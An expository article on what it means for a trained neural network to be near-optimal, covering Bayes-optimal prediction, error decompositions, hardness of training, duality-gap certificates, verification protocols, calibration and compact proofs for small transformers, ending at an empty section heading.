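# Whether trained neural networks can be shown near-optimal for their task

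## What "near-optimal" means for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes an output from an input, such as a label from an image, a probability for each possible next word from the first half of a sentence, or a move from a chess position. To set the weights, a training program starts with random values, runs the network on examples, and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the process, often millions of times. This is called gradient descent. In its most common form, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only one example or a small batch. Some systems train on a reward to raise instead of a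 loss to lower, and the term "training objective" covers both.

Calling a trained network "near-optimal" is incomplete without a standard for what counts as optimal, and people who disagree about whether a network is near-optimal have often assumed different standards. Because training can spend weeks reducing a single number, the loss, people may infer that the resulting network must be close to the best possible. That inference may well be right in a particular case. Biologists argued over a similar inference about natural selection long before anyone trained a large network.

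### Best at what, and out of what

In *Optimization principles, revisited*, a lecture on optimality in brains and eyes, the physicist Bialek (2026) asks anyone who calls something the best of all possibilities to define "best" and say what they count as possible. For a trained network, that means specifying the quantity scored, the distribution of cases, the information and resources allowed, and the set of alternatives.

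A coin example illustrates all four. Half the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.2, and the other half with probability 0.8. A forecaster sees repeated tosses of one coin drawn at random but doesn't know which kind it is. (In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on this source and on harder ones.) Suppose the first toss is a head. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is the 0.8 kind is now 0.8, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No forecast based only on that toss can do better, on average, than 0.68.

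Now take a network that outputs 0.65. Is it near-optimal?

If the score is how often the network calls the next toss correctly, the network is exactly optimal, since forecasts of 0.65 and 0.68 both lead to calling heads. If the score depends on the probability itself, the network is slightly off. Changing the distribution so that nine in ten coins are of the 0.2 sort lowers the best forecast after one head to about 0.38, which makes 0.65 a bad answer. Changing the information by letting the forecaster see which coin it is makes the best forecast 0.8 or 0.2. If the set of alternatives includes only forecasters that ignore the first toss, the network beats the best of them, which always answers 0.5.

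The usual way to fix the four items is to compare the network with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss under the true data distribution among all predictors that receive the same information. The alternatives then include every possible function of the input, regardless of how much computation it requires. The loss function must still be specified. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, which concerns human perceptual judgements, defines a decision rule as Bayes-optimal under a particular loss function, so a different loss can make a different rule optimal.

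In classification, where the output is one label out of several and the score is the rate of mistakes, the optimal rule is to always pick the most probable label for the input. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this rule the Bayes classifier, and the probability that it is wrong the Bayes error. The Bayes error is above zero whenever the input does not determine the label. After one head it is 32%, and no amount of training can lower it. Computing it requires full knowledge of the distribution, which nobody has for photographs or speech, so researchers have to estimate it on real datasets.

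### The gap under log loss

Most networks that output probabilities, including language models, are trained to minimize log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin gives a loss of one bit per toss. A confident forecast has a small loss when it is right and a large one when it is wrong.

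Log loss has a property that makes "near-optimal" easy to state exactly. Write x for what the predictor has seen, p(y|x) for the true chance of outcome y after x (averaged over anything hidden, such as which coin it is), and q(y|x) for the network's forecast. After x, the network's expected loss is

−Σ p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x)

and a predictor that outputs p itself has expected loss

−Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

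Subtract the second from the first:

Σ p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ].

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the logarithm is concave, the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So p is the Bayes-optimal predictor. The gap to the optimum is the network's expected loss minus that of the best system with the same information, and it equals this divergence averaged over the network's inputs x.

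Here is the coin after one head, for four possible forecasts:

| Forecast of another head | Error rate when calling the toss | Expected log loss (bits) | Gap to the optimum (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.68 | 32% | 0.904 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 32% | 0.907 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 32% | 0.962 | 0.058 |
| 0.51 | 32% | 0.990 | 0.086 |

All four forecasters have the lowest possible error rate, but their log losses differ. The network that outputs 0.65 has a log loss about 0.003 bits above the lowest possible.

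The same network looks much worse when compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias and loses only 0.722 bits per toss. The network's extra loss relative to this predictor, called its regret, is about 0.185 bits. But even the Bayes-optimal forecaster has a regret of 0.182 bits, because one toss is weak evidence about the coin's bias. Better training could therefore remove only about 0.003 bits of the network's regret.

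The identity holds only when the test cases come from the distribution that defines p. If every test coin is a 0.8 coin, a forecast of 0.75 does better than 0.68, and the measured gap is negative. Feder and Urbanke warn that this can happen in their own tests when they hold some of the source's parameters fixed. If a system beats the Bayes-optimal predictor, then the test distribution differs from the one used to derive the predictor, the sample favored the system by chance, or the system had information the predictor lacked.

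### Where a gap comes from

There are three reasons a trained network might give 0.65 when the answer is 0.68. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, introduced the standard split by adding a third term to an older two-term split.

Approximation error remains even with the best weights, because the model class, the set of functions that the architecture can represent, may not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor. If the class can only output a constant, its best member outputs 0.5 and loses 0.096 bits after a head. The universal approximation theorems, which guarantee that a large enough network can come close to almost any reasonable function, address only this error. de Hoop, Lassas and Wong (2020), in *Deep learning architectures for nonlinear operator functions and nonlinear inverse problems*, point out that the theorems leave out the errors from training and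 generalisation, which matter just as much.

Estimation error comes from having too little data. Training lowers the average loss on a sample, and the sample differs from the distribution it came from. Suppose the true chance of a head following a head is 0.68. If the training set contains 100 sequences that begin with a head, it would be ordinary for only 65 of them to have a head on the second toss. The forecast that minimises the loss on this sample is 0.65, so even a training run that reaches that minimum ends 0.003 bits from the optimum.

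Optimisation error comes from stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum. With a million training sequences, the best fit to the sample would be almost exactly 0.68, so a network that still output 0.65 would need more training. A network that output 0.65 because it had too little data would have the same gap and look identical from the outside, but it would need more data instead.

Bottou and Bousquet write the total excess loss as the sum of approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error, which must be traded off when data and computing time are limited. A larger model class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. When data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the optimiser can run until its own error is negligible. When computing time is the limit, a rough minimisation over many examples can beat a precise one over few. They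 compared four gradient methods under a time limit and found that the stochastic ones, which were the worst at minimising the loss on the sample, gave the best results on new data, so a better optimiser is not necessarily a better learner. The calculation covers models that are linear in their weights with a convex loss, so it does not transfer directly to neural networks.

Definitions of optimisation error differ. Bottou and Bousquet measure it on the true distribution, where it can be negative because a network whose training is stopped early sometimes does better on new cases than the exact minimiser would. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a mathematical review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), measures it on the training sample, where it is always at least zero.

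### Five claims that are easy to run together

"The network has been optimised" can slide, within a paragraph, through at least five different claims.

The claim that the training loss is low is the weakest of them, because a loss can only be judged against the lowest loss achievable on the task. In the coin example, 0.904 bits is barely better than the one bit of blind guessing, yet no predictor can beat it. Conversely, if each training sequence carries a serial number, a big enough network can memorise the outcomes and bring its training loss close to zero without learning to predict the next coin.

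Saying that a network is near the minimum of the training loss is a claim about how well the optimizer searched and about the training sample. The network that learned 0.65 from 100 sequences is exactly at that minimum. Its loss is lower than the Bayes-optimal predictor's on the training data (0.934 bits against 0.937) but higher on new coins.

The claim that the network is near the Bayes optimum is about the true distribution, and it is the claim made precise by the identity above. Checking it requires knowing or estimating the optimal predictor's loss.

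A network can be near the best achievable with the same resources without being near the Bayes optimum. For example, the best rule for a machine that remembers only the latest coin toss is to predict heads with probability 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail. Its loss stays at 0.904 bits per toss, far from the Bayes optimum, while a forecaster that counts all the tosses soon approaches 0.722 bits.

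Russell and Subramanian formalized this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible in any interesting environment because computing the action takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under their alternative, bounded optimality, an agent is optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run in its environment. Data are a resource too, and Theisen and colleagues note that a model trained on only N samples may have little chance of reaching the Bayes error. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* makes a similar point about people in perception research. If an experimenter's definition of optimal precision leaves out the noise in how people give their responses, nobody can reach it, so everyone will look suboptimal.

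A system near the Bayes optimum must also be near the best achievable with its resources, provided both are measured by the same score on the same cases, because nothing can beat the Bayes optimum on average. But a system can be near the best achievable with its resources and still be far from the Bayes optimum, as in the example of the machine that remembers only one toss.

A network is well engineered if it meets a specification, which states what the network must do, under which conditions and within which tolerances, whether or not training measured any of this. An average can hide a violation. Suppose the forecasts are perfect except after one history of tosses that turns up once in a million sequences, where the output is nonsense and adds five bits to the loss. The gap rises by 0.000005 bits, too little to notice on a loss curve, but the network fails any specification that requires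 a sensible forecast after every history.

### Two directions of inference

So far this section has covered what would make a network near-optimal. People also use optimality as a step in arguments that run in two directions.

The forward inference goes from "something optimised this system for X" to "this system is near-optimal for X". In biology its strong form is adaptationism, which *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* describes as, roughly, the idea that selection is the only important influence on evolution, so that traits typically reach their optimal values. The inference needs a further premise, that the process gets close to the optimum. *Optimality Explanations* identifies this premise in work on how animals forage, where a model identifies the locally best strategy and the explanation then assumes that the evolving population settles there. For a trained network, the equivalent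 assumption is that all three error terms are small. Theorists often make part of this assumption explicitly. In the review by Jiao and colleagues, two of the three families of analysis set the optimisation error to zero at the start, so their guarantees apply to an ideal minimiser and don't establish whether training finds it.

The backward inference goes from the observation that a system looks optimal for X to the conclusion that X shaped it. Bialek retells the standard cautionary tale, from the biologists Gould and Lewontin, about the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the surfaces between the rounded arches and the dome above them. The dome needed the spandrels, and artists used them for religious images, which fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels for the images. Bialek's less familiar moral is that the spandrels may still be a very good solution to a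 harder problem, since many shapes would have displayed the images well but only a few would have held up the dome. Being good at X is informative only when X is hard, meaning that an arbitrary design would probably be bad at it. In the coin table, for example, any forecast above 0.5 after a head attains the lowest possible error rate, so attaining that rate is almost no evidence of what a network learned.

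A more general obstacle is that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine an agent's goal and its way of pursuing that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this, and also proves that a preference for simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. For example, an agent that always pulls the left lever may be competent and want what that lever gives, or it may be incompetent and want what the right lever gives.

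With networks, engineers at least know the training objective, but they can still be wrong about which features of the data shaped a behaviour. For example, the network discussed earlier outputs 0.65 after one head, while the best forecast for its two-sort bag of coins is 0.68. If every bias from 0 to 1 had been equally likely (a source that Feder and Urbanke also used), the best forecast would have been about 0.67, which is closer to the network's output. Someone who saw only this output and inferred the training data that would make it optimal would pick the wrong bag. After ten heads in a row, the best forecasts are easier to tell apart, at 0.80 for the two-sort bag and 0.92 for the other. Even then, a match would show only that the forecasts agree. Feder and Urbanke caution, about their own close agreements, that equal loss does not establish that the network computes the Bayesian answer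 by Bayesian steps.

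## What theorems can prove about training and about a finished network

The forward inference assumes that training gets close to the optimum. A theorem could establish this for every network that a training procedure produces under stated assumptions. A theorem could also provide the basis for a certificate, which is a checkable proof that one particular finished network is within a stated distance of a stated optimum, however it was trained.

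### Hardness in the worst case

The oldest results are discouraging. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that read the inputs, and an output node that reads the hidden nodes. Each node outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold and −1 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce all the labels in a given list of examples is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found answers quickly would also give a fast way to solve the travelling salesman problem and many others for which none is known.

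The proof translates the set-splitting puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide items into two piles so that no group on a given list ends up entirely in one pile. For example, with three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position (100, 010 and 001). Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member (110 and 011), and the input 000 is also positive. Each of the two hidden nodes corresponds to a plane through the cube of possible inputs. Some extra examples rule out the other options for the output node, so together the two planes must cut off every negative point from 000 without cutting off any positive point. A plane that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off their sum, 110, so no plane can cut off every member of a group. The items cut off by each plane therefore form the two piles. Here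 {1, 3} and {2} work, and the matching planes are −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½. A fast and infallible method for training three-node networks could therefore be used to solve set-splitting puzzles.

The theorem implies that any fast algorithm will fail on some training sets, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. But the training sets in the proof encode puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect photographs or sentences to resemble them, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in typical cases.

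The theorem also applies only to a fixed network. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy to fit, and they gave one such case. Training is also NP-complete for a variant whose output node computes exclusive-or. But a single node can fit any examples that this variant can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming can train that node in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A more familiar way to make the problem easier by enlarging the model is to use a very wide network. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) recounts proofs that gradient descent from random weights can fit all the training examples as the width grows towards infinity, although in the cases those proofs cover, the hidden neurons hardly move from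 their starting values.

Later work extended the hardness results to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a node that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) survey these results in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with no hidden neurons. For fully connected networks with two inputs and two outputs, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which theorists believe is harder than any NP-complete problem. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, trace the extra difficulty to the assumption that weights are exact real numbers. If the weights must fit in a limited number of bits, as they do on a computer, ReLU training is only NP-complete. They too describe their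 results as worst-case.

Finding the smallest adequate network is no easier. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), finding the minimum number of hidden neurons in a two-hidden-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with a single input. There is usually no practical way to check whether a trained network is as compact as possible.

Exact algorithms exist for training very small networks. Brand and colleagues give one that runs in polynomial time for ReLU networks of any constant size in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. They also show how to convert any constant-size ReLU network into one that has the same depth, is at least as expressive, and can be trained by their method. But polynomial time can still be impractically long. An earlier exact algorithm, which Pilanci and Ergen describe as the best known before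 their own, takes about 2^m × n^(dm) steps for n examples, d inputs and m neurons. For a thousand examples, ten inputs and five neurons, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

### Training that provably succeeds

Theorems that prove near-optimality assume something about the data, the architecture or both. In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) prove one for in-context learning, in which a model uses a few labelled examples in its input to classify a new case without changing its weights.

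In their setting, each task has two clouds of points in d-dimensional space, one centred on a vector μ and the other on −μ, with Gaussian noise of size one in every direction. The label gives the cloud. Each task has its own μ, of length R, but the μ's of all the tasks lie in one shared k-dimensional subspace. A metalearner is an algorithm that trains on many related tasks in order to need fewer examples on the next one, and here it can benefit by picking up the shared subspace. The theorem compares how many labelled examples of a new task different learners need to reach a small constant error:

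| Learner | Examples needed on a new task |
| --- | --- |
| Any algorithm that sees only the new task | at least of order d/R⁴ |
| The trained transformer | at most of order k/R⁴, times logarithmic factors |
| Any algorithm that also receives the exact subspace | at least of order k/R⁴ |

Training on order dk/R² tasks is enough for the guarantee. The transformer is "almost optimal" in the sense that no method can improve on order k/R⁴ examples. In the paper's simulation, d was 500 and k was 30, so learning the subspace can cut the number of examples by a factor of about 17, ignoring constants and logarithms.

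The word "almost" covers more than the logarithmic factors. The bounds match on the number of examples needed for a fixed small error, but they leave a wider gap in the error itself. With unlimited examples, the proven upper bound on the transformer's error shrinks at best like e^(−cR), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while the lower bound for any algorithm shrinks like e^(−c′R²).

The transformer is also a very simple one. It has a single layer of linear attention, meaning that it leaves out the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into weights. After further simplification its prediction is the sign of

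(average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)ᵀ W x,

where x is the new point and the matrix W is all that training adjusts. Since the output is linear in W, the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. An existing theorem identifies the direction in which W settles, and most of the new proof goes into showing that this W behaves much like a projection onto the shared subspace. Projecting the examples and then averaging them is what the best classifier with access to the subspace would do. In the simulation, after 20,000 training tasks, the transformer came close to that classifier's accuracy and beat two standard methods that lacked the subspace. Magen and Vardi leave deeper transformers with softmax attention to future work, and for those the training loss is no longer convex.

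Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, claim more for a different architecture. A selective state-space model, of which Mamba is an example, reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state, which it updates by the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,

where the matrices A_t and B_t depend on the input. Their tasks are sequences in which a hidden quantity evolves linearly with Gaussian noise and the model sees only noisy measurements of it. If the parameters of such a process are known, the best estimate of the hidden quantity comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering whose update has the same form as the rule above. (Their rearrangement of the filter drops a factor from one matrix, but the slip is harmless because the model can use the correct matrix just as well.) Their first theorem is that after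 training on enough tasks, the model's predictions converge to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which must also infer the parameters, as the sequence grows.

The theorem assumes that the architecture is expressive enough (zero approximation error), that the number of training tasks goes to infinity (zero estimation error) and that training reaches a global optimum (zero optimisation error). Under these assumptions, any architecture converges to the Bayes optimum, because the function that minimises expected squared error is always the conditional mean. The theorem gives the forward inference the premise it needs only if these assumptions hold, and showing that they do is the hard part of the question.

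A second theorem shows that when measurement noise is correlated over time, a predictor that treats the noise as independent does worse than the state-space model, by a ratio that grows without limit as the correlation approaches one. Zhang and Xing take this as a limit on transformers, but their formal comparison replaces the transformer with a predictor that minimises a sum of squared distances to the past observations. That predictor outputs the average of those observations, shrunk slightly towards zero. The theorem applies to a real transformer only to the extent that the transformer computes something similar.

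In a simulation, Zhang and Xing compared a one-layer state-space model with a one-layer linear transformer of similar size on sequences with a four-dimensional hidden state. Both predicted from the previous 32 observations. As the number of training tasks rose towards 100,000, the state-space model's excess error over a numerical approximation of the Bayes optimum fell almost to zero, while the linear transformer's levelled off above it. The plateau is decent evidence that one layer of linear attention is too small a model class for these tasks. It provides little evidence about full transformers, and Zhang and Xing list larger models and natural language as the next step.

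Some theorems compare a trained network with an existing method. De Hoop and colleagues designed a network to recover wave speed inside a body from surface measurements, and they claim to prove that the trained network does at least as well as the classical reconstruction procedures. They say it is an open question how close those procedures are to optimal.

### A better rival and a lower bound

A flat loss curve is weak evidence that a finished network is near the minimum of its training loss. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, analyse a toy model whose output is the product of K weights and whose target is 1, so setting every weight to 1 solves the problem. If K is 10 and every weight starts at 0.1, gradient descent needs at least 12 million units of time just to double the weights to 0.2, where one unit is the time in which a constant slope of one would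 move a weight by one. For nearly all of that time, the loss stays very close to its starting value.

It is simple in principle to prove that a network is not optimal, because finding one better network is enough. If a network has a loss of 0.35 and another with the same architecture has a loss of 0.30 on the same data, the first is at least 0.05 above the minimum. To prove that a network is nearly optimal, we need a lower bound on the loss of every possible network with that architecture. Pilanci and Ergen found a way to compute such a bound for two-layer ReLU networks.

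### The duality gap of a two-layer network

Their network multiplies its input by a weight vector uⱼ at each hidden neuron, applies the ReLU, and adds up the results with output weights αⱼ. Training minimises half the squared error on the n training examples plus a penalty on large weights:

½‖f − y‖² + (β/2) Σ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²),

where f is the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs, y is the list of targets and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem isn't convex, because the ReLU has a kink and the two layers of weights multiply each other.

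The rewriting starts from the fact that each neuron is on for some training examples and off for the others. Once this on–off pattern is fixed, the neuron is a linear function of its input. The examples that switch a neuron on must all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, which limits the patterns it can produce. With two inputs and 100 examples, at most 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide the examples are possible.

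The next step is to replace the neurons with a pair of linear functions for every possible pattern, one for positive output weights and one for negative. Each function must be non-negative on the examples where its pattern is on and non-positive where it is off. These constraints are linear, and the outputs now depend linearly on the new variables. Doubling uⱼ while halving αⱼ leaves the outputs unchanged, so an optimal network balances the two, which simplifies the penalty on each neuron to β times the length of αⱼuⱼ. The resulting problem is convex. Pilanci and Ergen prove that its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network has enough hidden neurons (at most n + 1 are needed), and they give a formula for converting the convex problem's solution into network weights.

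Every convex problem of this kind has a dual, a second problem whose feasible points each give a lower bound on the first. Here a feasible point is a list z of n numbers, one per training example, such that no neuron with a weight vector of length one or less has outputs whose inner product with z exceeds β in size. For any such z, every network of this form has a training loss of at least

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖².

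One can check this by hand. Half the squared error is at least zᵀ(y − f) − ½‖z‖², because ½‖(y − f) − z‖² is never negative. The condition on z ensures that zᵀf is at most the weight penalty. Half the squared error plus the penalty is therefore at least zᵀy − ½‖z‖², the expression above.

The duality gap is the trained network's loss minus this lower bound, and that loss can't exceed the global minimum by more than the gap. Because the problem is convex, the best choice of z makes the lower bound equal to the minimum, so for a wide enough network the certificate can in principle be exact.

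A minimal example has one training input, 1, with target 1, one hidden neuron and β = 0.2. The condition on z becomes |z| ≤ 0.2, and z = 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. A network with both weights at 0.8 outputs 0.64 and has a loss of 0.1928, which is within 0.0128 of the global minimum. A network with both weights at zero has a loss of 0.5. Its gradient is zero, so training that started there would produce a flat loss curve, but the lower bound shows that the loss could be as much as 0.32 lower. The best weights, both about 0.894, reach 0.18 exactly. Choosing z = 0.1 instead gives a valid but looser bound of 0.095.

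All of this concerns the training loss. The targets y come from the training sample, and the minimum is the lowest loss, including the penalty, that any weights can reach on that sample. The network that learned 0.65 from 100 coin sequences would pass such a test despite its estimation error. The penalty also pulls the optimum away from the targets, so the best network in the small example outputs 0.8 when the target is 1.

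The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The condition on z has to hold for every possible neuron, so checking it means going through the patterns, and their number grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs and a thousand examples, the bound on the number of patterns is about 5 × 10²¹. More precisely, the computation time grows exponentially with the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions that the inputs span. Pilanci and Ergen note that this exponential dependence can't be avoided unless P = NP. The method is therefore still subject to the hardness results, but it shows that the difficulty lies in the dimension of the data. For a fixed dimension, the computation time is polynomial in the number of examples and neurons.

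Solving the convex problem with a random sample of the patterns takes less computation, and Pilanci and Ergen report that it often finds better solutions than ordinary training. But leaving out patterns also removes conditions on z, so the resulting number may no longer be a lower bound and, in general, does not certify that a network is near-optimal. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies the sampled version to preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. It relies on a later result that the sampled problem has the same optimum as the full one under mild conditions, so any claim of global optimality there depends on those conditions holding.

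Extending the exact method to deeper networks has been slow. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) covers convolutional networks, which are often used for images, with two or three layers. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) says exact versions for deeper networks are computationally intractable because the number of variables grows exponentially. It offers a different convex formulation for quantised networks, whose weights take only a few values, but acknowledges that exact training remains intractable.

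### Auditing a larger network

Yeganegi and colleagues try to get some of the same assurance for deeper networks by systematically building alternatives to the finished network. They refit its last layer, retrain single blocks, or rebuild it in segments, then measure each complete alternative on the same loss. Any alternative with a lower loss proves that the finished network's loss is above the optimum by at least the difference.

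If no rival beats the network, the network has only passed the tests that the auditors ran. Yeganegi and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network. Infinitely many times during training, its last layer reaches the exact optimum for the current earlier layer, yet the network as a whole converges to a loss above the global minimum. To conclude that the gap is small, an auditor also needs what they call coverage. For squared loss, the rough idea is that if the tests together can push the outputs in every direction that matters, and none of them reduces the loss by much, there can't be much error left to remove.

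Yeganegi and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, in an experiment where they knew the true minimum in advance. Eight tests covered all 240 output directions in the audit, and the resulting bounds were within factors of 1.74 to 3.02 of the true gap. That is tight for a network this deep, but the setting was artificial. The network's task was to copy another network's outputs, and the audit covered a fixed sample. Like the duality gap, the bound applies only to the loss on that sample, and they require separate evidence for any claim about new data.

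A proof about the training procedure can make an audit unnecessary. Yeganegi and colleagues cite Akiyama's 2025 theorem that one layer-by-layer training method reaches the global minimum for fully connected networks. The theorem's conditions include an activation function whose slope stays well away from zero, which rules out the ReLU.

### Checking a model on new data

Certifying that a network is near-optimal on the true distribution requires a bound on how well any model in some class could do on new cases. The network's own error is easy to measure, because the number of fresh examples needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. Bounding the error of the best model in the class is harder, and the obvious way to do it is to learn that model from scratch.

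Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether an untrusted helper could reduce the data this requires. The helper, or prover, has plenty of data and provides a model and evidence that no model in the class is much better. The verifier has little data and must reject bad models even if the prover is dishonest.

A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "answer yes when x is at least t", and the prover names a point s. Let A be the probability of drawing a yes example below s, and B the probability of drawing a no example at or above s. A rule with its threshold at or above s gets every yes example below s wrong, and a rule with its threshold at or below s gets every no example at or above s wrong, so every rule has an error of at least the smaller of A and B. The verifier only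 has to estimate these two probabilities. If the prover picks s so that A and B are equal, the rule with its threshold at s has an error of A + B, which is twice the lower bound, so the verifier can certify that its error is at most twice that of the best rule in the class.

For a class with d separate thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d for verification and as d for learning. Verification needs fewer examples because checking a sample against a fully specified distribution over d outcomes takes about √d draws, while estimating the distribution takes about d. They also exhibit a class for which verification needs nearly as many examples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later showed that a square-root reduction is about the largest possible. For a class of VC dimension d (the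 largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), certifying that a model is within ε of the best takes at least about √d/ε² examples under any protocol.

Many learning algorithms provably produce a model close to the best in its class only if the inputs follow an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and no finite sample can establish that data are truly Gaussian. In *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) instead test only the properties of the distribution that the proof uses, an approach now known as testable learning. The test compares averages of products of a few input variables with the values that a Gaussian would give. If the data pass, then with high probability the model is within ε of the best in the class, even if the data aren't Gaussian. Truly Gaussian data will probably pass.

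Their main example is the class of halfspaces, the functions that a single node in Blum and Rivest's network can compute. For n inputs, the running time is about n raised to a power of order 1/ε⁴, so the exponent is in the thousands when ε = 0.1. For some richer classes, they prove that an algorithm that must test the assumption needs about 2^n steps, while about 2^√n are enough if the assumption is taken for granted. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the idea to data that may differ between training and use. Its test must accept when the inputs have the same distribution in both.

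Unlike the duality gap, the guarantees in both lines of work hold for new data. But the classes of functions they cover are tiny compared with what a modern network can represent, and the comparison is always with the best function in the class, which may be far from the Bayes optimum.

### Calibration as optimality against a few rivals

Near-optimality is much easier to certify if a network is compared with only a small set of alternatives. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers only alternatives made by adjusting the network's final forecasts, for instance by changing every 0.65 to 0.68. The paper links near-optimality among these alternatives to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, for example 70% of the time among all the cases to which it gives a 70% chance. A proper loss,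 such as log loss or squared error, has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals the true probability.

For squared error, let f be the forecast and y the outcome, 0 or 1. Call an adjustment η(f) to the forecast gentle if it lies between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than f does. The smooth calibration error, s, is the largest average of η(f)(y − f) that any gentle adjustment achieves. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster, because then y − f averages to zero at every value of f. Replacing each forecast f with f + sη(f), where η is the adjustment that achieves s, changes the average squared error by −2s² plus at most s², so the error falls by at least s². Therefore, if no gentle adjustment can lower the loss by more than g, the smooth calibration error is at most √g. Conversely, no gentle adjustment can lower the loss by more than 2s.

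Networks trained on a proper loss are often well calibrated, and Błasiok and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If a simple adjustment of the outputs would noticeably lower the loss, a large network can usually make that adjustment itself, and training could well find it. This explanation doesn't require the network to be near a global optimum. Testing for such an adjustment takes only forecasts and outcomes, so the test applies to a network of any size with yes-or-no outcomes.

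However, we can infer very little from calibration about the gap to the Bayes optimum. In the coin example, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and replacing 0.5 with another fixed number would not improve its forecasts. But it falls well short of the optimum because it ignores the coin's history.

### Compact proofs for small transformers

If the task is simple enough, one can prove a finished network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. A perfect score is possible on this task, so a proof that accuracy is at least 95% also proves that the network is within five percentage points of optimal. Such a proof covers every possible input, so there is no sampling error.

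The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are about 16.8 million inputs, which is manageable, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64. A compact proof replaces most of those runs with reasoning about the weights. In these networks, the attention mechanism assigns more attention to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number that received the most. If one can show that the largest number receives sufficiently more attention than the others, whatever they are, a single calculation covers many inputs.

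Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, and a more faithful understanding of how the network worked gave stronger ones. The main obstacle to scaling is what they call structureless noise, which is the many small deviations from the tidy algorithm in the trained weights, with no pattern a short proof could exploit. The proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, and the worst cases add up even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

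In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine pairs of reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The proofs by Gross and colleagues also cover only single-layer networks, in their case transformers with one attention head.

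## Experiments on prediction tasks whose best predictor can be computed

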